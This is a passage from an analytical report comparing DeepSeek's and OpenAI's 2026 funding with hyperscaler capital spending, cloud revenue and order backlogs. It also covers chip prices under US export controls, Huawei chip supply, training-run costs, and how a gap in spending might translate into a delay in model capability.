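| OpenAI's autumn round so far, $11 billion | 1.5%, 5.5 days | 1.4%, 5.2 days | 1.1%, 4.0 days |
| DeepSeek's second round, $15.8 billion | 2.2%, 7.9 days | 2.0%, 7.4 days | 1.6%, 5.8 days |
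| OpenAI's autumn target, $20 billion | 2.7%, 10.0 days | 2.6%, 9.4 days | 2.0%, 7.3 days |
| DeepSeek's two rounds, $23.4 billion | 3.2%, 11.7 days | 3.0%, 11.0 days | 2.3%, 8.5 days |
| OpenAI's two rounds, up to $142 billion | 19.5%, 71 days | 18.3%, 67 days | 14.2%, 52 days |

If the hyperscalers' capital spending reaches $1 trillion in 2027, DeepSeek would have to raise $21.7 billion in its next round to cover the same eight days. OpenAI's total fundraising in 2026 would cover more than two months of the hyperscalers' spending at this year's rate.

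### Where the ratios mislead

Treating a funding round as a year's budget can overstate or understate what a company spends annually. If DeepSeek spread its round over three years, the money would cover less than three days of hyperscaler spending in each year. OpenAI's round understates its annual spending. The company expects to take in $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and use up $45 billion of cash, so it expects to spend about $80 billion in the year. That is 11% of ICICI's total, four times the percentage for its autumn target.

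Yearly spending is also the fairer basis for comparing the two AI companies. If DeepSeek spends the money from both of its 2026 rounds in one year, plus $1 billion of revenue, OpenAI's $80 billion is 3.3 times DeepSeek's spending. If DeepSeek spreads the money over three years and adds $1 billion of revenue each year, OpenAI's figure is about nine times DeepSeek's annual spending.

It is also a little unfair to compare one company with five. Microsoft alone spent $45.2 billion on capex in the September quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). DeepSeek's round equals 32 days of that spending, and OpenAI's target equals 41 days. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the quarter, so it fell short by at least $4.8 billion, nearly a third of DeepSeek's round. DeepSeek's round equals four months of spending by Oracle, the smallest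 spender of the five, with an estimated $47 billion for the year.

Some of the capex, such as spending on warehouses or on servers for ordinary websites, has little to do with AI. It is unclear how much to subtract. The finding that 85% of current cloud revenue is unrelated to AI is a poor guide, because most of the new equipment is for the business that the companies expect to grow. Jefferies' estimate of about $700 billion of AI-related capex in 2026 suggests that little should be subtracted. But even if half of the $729 billion had nothing to do with AI, DeepSeek's round would equal only 4.3% of the rest, or 16 days of that spending.

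The hyperscalers' annual capex is far larger than a funding round, whichever of these corrections is applied. The corrections matter much more for comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI, where a change of definition can turn nearly equal sums into a ratio of nine to one.

### How investors' money becomes cloud revenue

The sums also overlap because OpenAI pays some of its investors' money to the hyperscalers as rent. Adding its round to their capital spending could therefore count that money twice.

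The overlap concerns OpenAI far more than DeepSeek. DeepSeek raised its money from Chinese investors and, as far as anyone has reported, is not a significant customer of the American cloud companies. Even if OpenAI paid the five hyperscalers all $45 billion of cash it expects to use up in 2026, that would equal 6% of the $729 billion capex total, so double counting can't explain much of that total.

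OpenAI's effect on the hyperscalers' sales is harder to dismiss, because they cite those sales to justify building more data centers. Microsoft's quarterly filing shows $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the three months to September 30. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, calculated that this was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices. In the whole previous financial year, Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI, or about $6 billion a quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026).

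The $10 billion that OpenAI cut from its funding target is about what Microsoft earns from it in one quarter. It may also be about what OpenAI earned from all its customers in that quarter, since its reported growth implies third-quarter revenue of roughly $9.8 billion. That estimate would put first-half revenue at $12.7 billion, which is close to what an earlier disclosure suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, for a first-half total of about $12.4 billion. On these figures, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft nearly all of its revenue and needed investors' money to pay for staff, research and every other supplier.

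Microsoft had not yet received all of the $10 billion in cash. dasTECHNO reported that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June and $7.2 billion at the end of September, so OpenAI probably paid about $8.8 billion in cash during the quarter. The $10 billion also includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which OpenAI pays under their partnership rather than for renting servers.

Investors' money covers about $45 billion of OpenAI's $80 billion annual spending, or 56 cents of each dollar. At that proportion, about $5.6 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the September quarter, or 6%, originally came from OpenAI's investors. This rough estimate assumes that OpenAI pays every supplier from the same mixture of customers' and investors' money. It gives a better sense of the dependence on investors than the full $10 billion from OpenAI does, because part of that sum came from OpenAI's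 paying users.

Anthropic's customers paid it enough in the third quarter to cover its compute and infrastructure bill. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, found that the bill was $9.9 billion, or 58% of the quarter's $17 billion in revenue. A cloud provider that depends on Anthropic therefore relies mainly on Anthropic's customers, while one that depends on OpenAI also needs investors to keep buying OpenAI's shares. Critics of circular financing often treat the two companies as one problem despite this difference.

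The most visible loops are those in which a cloud provider invests in its own customer. In April, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon over a decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic later gave the minimum as $110 billion. Even if Amazon invests the full $25 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on the contract, the money will cover only 23% of the total, or a little over two years of average payments. Amazon's investment helps Anthropic sign a large contract early, but Anthropic has to find the other $85 billion from customers or other investors.

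### The labs' share of cloud sales

OpenAI accounted for at most 30% of the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, in the September quarter. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reported revenue of $33.2 billion for Azure and $63.9 billion for the broader Microsoft Cloud, which also includes office software. OpenAI's $10 billion is 30% of the Azure figure and 16% of the broader one, though its true share of Azure is somewhat lower because of the revenue sharing.

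OpenAI accounts for a much larger share of Microsoft's AI business. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI. At that share, the $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the financial year would put Microsoft's total AI revenue at about $34 billion.

A figure for the whole industry needs more guesswork. Adding Anthropic's compute bill to Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI gives $19.9 billion for the third quarter. Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Azure together took in about $110 billion, or $141 billion with all of Microsoft Cloud:

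$19.9 billion ÷ $110 billion = 18%

$19.9 billion ÷ $141 billion = 14%

Anthropic buys some of its computing power elsewhere, which makes these percentages too high, but OpenAI also rents from Amazon, which makes them too low. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with Business Today's August report that only 15% of cloud revenue came from AI. If that were still true, OpenAI and Anthropic would supply almost all of that AI revenue, leaving very little from every other company using AI in the cloud. More likely, the AI share has grown since then, or the 15% uses a narrow definition of AI revenue.

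The totals also depend on which services are counted. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) counted only cloud infrastructure services and gave Amazon, Microsoft and Google 63% of the world market, or about $90 billion. Business Today's total for the same companies and quarter was higher, at $126 billion, probably because it included office software. Synergy also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the fastest-growing smaller cloud providers. Its market total may therefore count some spending twice, first when a business pays OpenAI to use a model and again when OpenAI rents the servers to run it.

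### The labs' share of order backlogs

A cloud provider's backlog is the value of signed contracts for services it has yet to deliver. OpenAI and Anthropic account for a far larger share of backlogs than of current sales. The telecomlive article *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*, citing The Information, put their share at roughly half of the leading American providers' $2 trillion total backlog.

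Newer figures for Microsoft and Amazon suggest a slightly lower share. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tallies signed contracts for AI computing power, includes OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's Azure and a combined $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic to Amazon. Anthropic has also committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

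| Provider | Backlog, September 30, 2026 | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Contracts as a share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | About $295 billion | 44% |
| Amazon | About $578 billion | $248 billion | 43% |

These percentages are probably too high, because AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including optional spending and the parts of some contracts that the labs have already used. Oracle probably depends on the labs even more, since all of its roughly $300 billion in the tally comes from OpenAI.

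AIStockWire's total for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, while Sean found $895.4 billion of compute and infrastructure commitments in the company's filing. Using the larger sum would raise the headline share only slightly, from 89% to about 91%.

Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft fails to deliver the capacity. OpenAI, which depends more on investors than Anthropic does, has published no comparable filing, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

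Comparing backlogs with annual capex also makes the backlogs look too large, because the contracts run for many years. Sean calculates that Anthropic's three guaranteed minimum payments average about $34 billion a year. That is about 6% of the roughly $590 billion that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft plan to spend on capex in 2026, so they are building for much more demand than Anthropic, the large customer with the firmest commitments, has guaranteed.

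Anthropic, though, has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after September 30, more than four times DeepSeek's second round. Before its stock market listing, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover those commitments nearly twice.

### China's cloud companies as a closer match

DeepSeek develops models, so its natural American counterparts are OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest Chinese counterparts to the hyperscalers are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, internet companies that build their own large data centers.

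TrendForce's estimate of $957 billion for 2026 covers the four Chinese companies and the five American ones. Subtracting $777 billion for the Americans leaves $180 billion, or about 1.2 trillion yuan, for the Chinese companies. Subtracting ICICI's lower American total leaves $228 billion. Both results are unreliable because a small difference in the American total changes the Chinese figure by a much larger percentage. For example, the Chinese figure would be smaller if TrendForce counts leased equipment that the $777 billion leaves out.

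Alibaba's plans suggest that $180 billion is too high. In February 2025 it pledged at least 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, an average of 127 billion a year. If Alibaba spent only that much in 2026, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu would together have to spend nearly 1.1 trillion yuan to reach the total. Alibaba's pledge is a minimum and nearly two years old, so its spending may well have grown, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

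A low estimate is about $76 billion, assuming each of the four companies spends as much as Alibaba's pledged average. This is only a rough figure because Baidu is much smaller than the others and ByteDance may spend more.

| Estimate for the four Chinese companies, 2026 | Capex | American capex as a multiple | DeepSeek's second round as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times Alibaba's pledged average | About $76 billion | 10 | 21% |
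| TrendForce's total minus $777 billion | About $180 billion | 4.3 | 9% |

The American companies therefore spend between four and ten times as much as the Chinese ones, and the higher end looks more likely. OpenAI raised about six times as much as DeepSeek in 2026, which falls within that range. DeepSeek's second round is tiny beside American capital spending but substantial in its own market, where it equals ten months of the spending Alibaba pledged.

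## What the money can buy in computing power

DeepSeek's $15.8 billion would buy about half of one large data center in Abilene, Texas, at the prices American companies pay, but less than a tenth of it at the prices sellers in Shenzhen ask for the same kind of chip. Export controls cause most of that difference, so comparing dollar amounts makes DeepSeek look better equipped than it can be.

### From dollars to chips

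The results are upper limits because the conversion assumes that DeepSeek spends the whole round on computing equipment and the buildings to house it, leaving nothing for salaries, electricity or a reserve.

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be a good measure of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, converts them into H100-equivalents in its *Methodology*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and a chip with twice its theoretical peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic counts as two. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software.

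Nvidia's newer B300 costs roughly $40,000 on its own, according to Epoch AI. It also needs a server, cooling and fast connections to other chips. The investment bank Morgan Stanley put a finished rack of 72 such chips at about $4 million, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reported. The rack then needs a building and a power supply. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of power for its computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. In round numbers:

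$4 million ÷ 72 = $55,600 per chip in a finished rack

$55,600 × (38 ÷ 26) = $81,200 per chip in a working data center

$15.8 billion ÷ $81,200 = about 195,000 chips

The Abilene site is a useful comparison because OpenAI uses it and Epoch AI has studied it closely. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists 824 megawatts of computing equipment, a capital cost of $31.2 billion and computing power equal to 1.02 million H100s. The first of the site's eight buildings holds around 50,000 chips that together match 127,000 H100s, so each chip equals about 2.5 H100s. At that ratio, DeepSeek's 195,000 chips would equal 495,000 H100s, or 49% of Abilene. By cost, $15.8 billion is 51% of Abilene's $31.2 billion. The two results are not fully independent because both use Epoch AI's estimate of building costs, but the rack price comes from another source.

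This is the high case, which American law prevents DeepSeek from reaching. In the low case, DeepSeek would buy B300s on China's gray market. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a server there costs up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. With eight chips in a server, that is $425,000 per chip, or about $451,000 with the same $25,600 per chip added for the building. At that price, the money would buy 35,000 chips.

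DeepSeek could also buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei has published no price for its Ascend 950DT, but Epoch AI considers $20,000 a reasonable assumption. If servers and buildings add the same percentage to the price as they do for Nvidia chips, each chip would cost about $40,600 installed, and the round would pay for 390,000 of them. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100.

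| What DeepSeek buys | Installed cost per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at American prices (high case) | $81,200 | 195,000 | 495,000 | 49% |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | $40,600 | 390,000 | 195,000 | 19% |
| Nvidia B300 at the highest Chinese price (low case) | $451,000 | 35,000 | 89,000 | 9% |

A data center in Inner Mongolia provides a rough check on the Huawei estimate. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site that uses older Huawei chips, cost an estimated $8.4 billion, and provides 123,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, $15.8 billion would buy 231,000. The real Chinese cost could be quite different, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every site, regardless of its chips or location. Still, around 200,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of Abilene's computing power, is a fair estimate of the most DeepSeek could get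 by spending the whole round on Chinese chips.

Abilene is the third-largest known AI data center, behind sites in Tennessee and Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Data Centers* and its site records.

### Export controls and the price in China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it relaxed the rules slightly in January 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider export licenses for Nvidia's H200 case by case. BIS had previously refused them by default, as its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains. The H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory, and is a generation behind the B300, which remains banned.

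China also limits purchases. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data centers receiving state money to use only Chinese AI chips. It is unclear whether that would apply to DeepSeek, which has sold a small stake to state investors. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chips tripled in price to as much as $82,000 in June 2026, after a customs freeze and a crackdown on smuggling. That price for such old equipment suggests that buyers cannot easily get anything better.

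For a time, Chinese companies could avoid both sets of rules by renting chips in Southeast Asian data centers that belonged to someone else. They could not avoid the rules by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May 31 confirming that a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license wherever it operates.

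That route narrowed sharply in November. On November 9, Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had set its overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese use. Ten days later, a new US rule took effect. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries." Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data center now needs a license if it uses advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

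The rule affected prices differently inside and outside China. Outside China, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for data centers serving Chinese customers, and rents dipped as Asian data centers looked for American clients, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Inside China, the reported price of a B300 server rose from $2.8 million on November 9 to as much as $3.4 million on November 26. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the later figure is the top of a range. Still, the rule clearly did not make Nvidia chips cheaper in Shenzhen, even though it made them easier for DeepSeek's American competitors to get.

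Even the low case may be too high. Buying 35,000 B300s would mean finding about 4,400 servers in a market where a few thousand chips for sale is newsworthy. A buyer that large would push the price up further, and its suppliers would risk prosecution in the United States.

Renting used to be attractive because it spreads the cost and avoids the wait for construction. In 2024 DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for an H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At that rate, $15.8 billion would rent about 300,000 of them for three years, electricity included. The rate is two years old, and foreign data centers now need a license to offer capacity on that scale. DeepSeek can still rent inside China, including from investors such as Tencent and China Mobile, but providers there face the same restrictions on getting chips.

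### Server prices are rising everywhere

American companies also face higher prices. Morgan Stanley expects a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, to cost about $7.8 million, nearly twice as much as a B300 rack. Memory accounts for about $2 million of that. Foxconn, which assembles such systems, puts the cost at $9.1 million per rack and up to $47 billion for a one-gigawatt data center, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At $47 billion per gigawatt, $15.8 billion would pay for 336 megawatts, compared with 416 megawatts at Epoch AI's estimate.

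A more expensive rack can still provide cheaper computing. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in tests with DeepSeek's R1 model, early Vera Rubin systems delivered five times as much performance per dollar as the GB200, an Nvidia system from the previous generation. Even if the final machines do only half as well, hyperscalers that pay twice as much for a rack will get more computing for their money. DeepSeek will face the higher memory prices without getting the faster chips.

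### Huawei's chips and the limits of supply

At American prices, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. At Chinese prices, the Ascend offers more. A B300 server at the highest Chinese price, which is five to six times the American price, delivers less than half as much computing per dollar as the Ascend, even after adding the cost of Huawei's servers. This comparison uses theoretical performance, and Nvidia's more mature software would narrow Huawei's advantage but probably not eliminate it.

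The Ascend 950DT is also better suited to serving users than its arithmetic speed suggests. A model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it writes an answer, so memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI calculates that the 950DT has the same memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, even at the B300's American price. This makes the chip a reasonable choice for that work, but a weaker one for training new models.

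Supply is the harder problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and less than the Abilene site alone contains. Only around 320,000 of the Huawei chips will be 950DTs, because China makes little of the high-bandwidth memory they need. DeepSeek's whole round could pay for more 950DTs than Huawei will make this year.

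DeepSeek would also have to compete with its own investors for Huawei's chips. After DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, running on those chips, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). This may be one reason DeepSeek wanted chipmakers to invest in its autumn round. SMIC makes the processors in Huawei's newest chips, and CXMT is the main Chinese source of their memory. However, no one has reported that either company promised DeepSeek priority, and Huawei decides who gets the finished chips.

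### DeepSeek's planned data center

DeepSeek has relied on a small staff and little property of its own, but since the spring it has been planning a large data center in Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city with abundant power and a cool climate. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) described the first sign of the project, job advertisements in April. Bloomberg later reported a site of roughly one gigawatt that could begin operating partially in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

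TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gives the most specific figure, at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, which DeepSeek would use to run its models rather than train them. The chips alone would cost about $3.2 billion at the assumed price. Servers and buildings would bring the total to $6.5 billion, or 41% of the round. The cluster would have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, or 8% of Abilene's.

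Those chips would fill only a small part of a one-gigawatt site. The older Huawei chips at the neighboring VNET site provide about 557 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If the new chips are no more efficient, 160,000 of them would need around 144 megawatts, a seventh of the planned capacity. The order therefore looks like a first phase, which fits the reports of a partial opening.

DeepSeek can't pay for the rest from this round. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion if the gigawatt counts only the power for computing equipment, and typically about $30 billion if it also counts cooling and other overheads. Both are more than the $23.4 billion DeepSeek raised in its two 2026 rounds. Construction is probably cheaper in Inner Mongolia than in Texas, but DeepSeek would most likely still need loans, a partner or the proceeds of its stock market listing to finish the site.

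The plan helps explain why DeepSeek raised so much. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) calls computing power the central priority of the round. It cites an analyst who thinks DeepSeek is already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and that most leading Chinese models will have 5 to 8 trillion by next year. If so, spending on computing could rise several times. However, the parameter counts are an outsider's estimate, and larger models do not always use all their parameters at once, so costs may grow more slowly than model size.

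### How long OpenAI's money lasts

OpenAI has no trouble buying the newest chips legally, but it uses up money far faster than DeepSeek could. At this year's expected rate of cash use, the autumn round would last only a few months:

$20 billion ÷ $3.75 billion a month = 5.3 months

$11 billion ÷ $3.75 billion a month = 2.9 months

At OpenAI's total spending of about $80 billion this year, the full $20 billion would last three months. The $130 billion reportedly on its balance sheet would last much longer at the same rate.

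OpenAI's computing bill will probably rise, because the company has promised to rent far more computing power than it uses today. AIStockWire's tally of signed contracts implies a total of about $726 billion for OpenAI, after subtracting Anthropic's $671.5 billion from the two companies' combined share. The full $20 billion autumn round would cover less than 3% of that. If OpenAI paid the full face value evenly over seven years, it would owe an average of $104 billion a year, and the round would cover ten weeks. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion for 2027, so a payment of that size would leave almost nothing for staff.

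Renting lets OpenAI use a data center it could not afford to buy. The autumn round would pay for only 64% of Abilene, but OpenAI did not have to pay for the site, since Oracle owns the chips. A rough estimate of what such a site costs its owner each year comes from spreading the servers over five years and the buildings over twenty, and adding electricity at Foxconn's figure of $1.3 billion per gigawatt:

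$4.3 billion + $0.5 billion + $1.1 billion = $5.9 billion a year

The actual rent must be higher because it also covers interest, staff and Oracle's profit. Still, $20 billion might cover the rent on Abilene for two or three years. But OpenAI owes the money even if its revenue stalls, as it did in October and November.

OpenAI has dropped a plan to expand Abilene and will put that capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that the site under construction in Shackelford County, Texas, will have a capacity of 2 gigawatts and 4.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. At $30 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, the site would cost $60 billion to $76 billion, or three to four times OpenAI's autumn target. DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 Huawei chips, due at around the same time, would provide 2% as much computing power as the site.

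### What a training run costs

DeepSeek became famous for spending very little. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, valued at $2 each hour. The figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, salaries, and the purchase of the chips. Many people mistook it for the full cost of building the model, which would suggest that a company like DeepSeek hardly needs $15.8 billion.

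Modern frontier models use more computing than V3, but less than the hyperscalers' budgets might suggest. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for every active parameter and every token, a token being a word or part of a word. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 30 times as large as V3's. At the same efficiency and $2 an hour, it would cost around $160 million.

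That is 1% of DeepSeek's second round. Again assuming V3's efficiency, such a run would take about 38 days on the low case's 89,000 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek might be less efficient on unfamiliar hardware, and Huawei's chips are harder to use for training. But even if the run cost three times as much and took three times as long, its size would not stop DeepSeek from building a model of this class.

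The final training run accounts for little of a frontier company's computing bill. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, roughly 60 times the estimated $160 million for the final run. The rest went to research, training other models and, probably most of all, answering customers' requests.

The public evidence on V4 concerns the cost of running it. According to index.vn's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR chips drive domestic AI expansion as DeepSeek V4 launches*, DeepSeek launched V4 with a 75% discount for developers and expected prices for the larger version, V4-Pro, to fall in the second half of 2026, once Huawei delivered its new chips in volume. But in September, Liang told investors that customers had stayed after price increases. One would expect prices to rise instead of falling if DeepSeek had more demand than its chips could serve.

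### Whether a spending gap means a capability gap

Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given capability, which can help developers with less money catch up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the computing. At that rate, V3's $5.6 million training run would now cost about $155,000.

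This makes it possible to turn a gap in spending into a gap in time. Suppose two companies have access to the same methods and one has r times as much computing power. The poorer company can match the richer one's present model after a delay of:

delay in years = ln(r) ÷ ln(6)

| Ratio of spending | What it compares | Implied delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | OpenAI's yearly spending and DeepSeek's, if DeepSeek spends both rounds in a year | 8 months |
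| 9 | The same, if DeepSeek spreads the money over three years | 15 months |
| 46 | The five hyperscalers' 2026 capex and DeepSeek's second round | 26 months |

The ratio of 46 implies a delay of only a little over two years. This comparison is the least useful of the three because the hyperscalers' data centers serve millions of businesses, and no company will use all of them to train one model. The first two rows are better comparisons but leave out the price of chips. If a dollar buys DeepSeek only two fifths as much computing as it buys OpenAI, which is the result for Huawei chips, those delays grow to about 14 and 21 months.

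The observed gap seems to be smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, measures the lag in months for open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek says that a version of V4 it released on October 17 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June, on tests that DeepSeek selected. That would be a lag of about four months, but OpenAI has released stronger models since.

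The formula probably overestimates the delay because it treats all spending as spending on better models. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, and the chips that serve them are not available for research. DeepSeek has far fewer users, so a larger share of its computing power can go into new models. It also owned chips before it raised any outside money.

Raschka's comparison gives another reason to doubt that money decides the rankings. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December, even though DeepSeek had raised $23.4 billion since June. But the new money has had almost no time to affect DeepSeek's models, so a better test will be whether DeepSeek takes the lead in 2027.

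Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, which favors a company with good researchers and few chips. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and most of those experiments fail. A company with ten times the computing power can try more ideas at once and test them on models large enough that the results are more likely to hold at full size.

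So how quickly methods spread is crucial. If DeepSeek can learn within months what works at OpenAI and Anthropic, it benefits from their experiments without paying for them, and the sixfold yearly gain is available to everyone. If the leading companies keep their methods secret, the one with more computing power also gets better algorithms, and the two advantages multiply. The short lag of the open-weight models suggests that methods have spread fairly quickly so far. But that lag is measured only on released models, so it would miss any lead that the American companies keep for internal use.

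The spending gap more directly affects how many people and companies a developer can serve. A company needs to find an efficient training method only once, but every additional customer requires more chips. DeepSeek is short of chips as well as money, and its position may get worse. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips, now about seven times as fast as Huawei's, to be 17.5 times as fast in 2027. DeepSeek could therefore build a model nearly as good as the best American ones and still be able to serve only a small share of the customers who want it.
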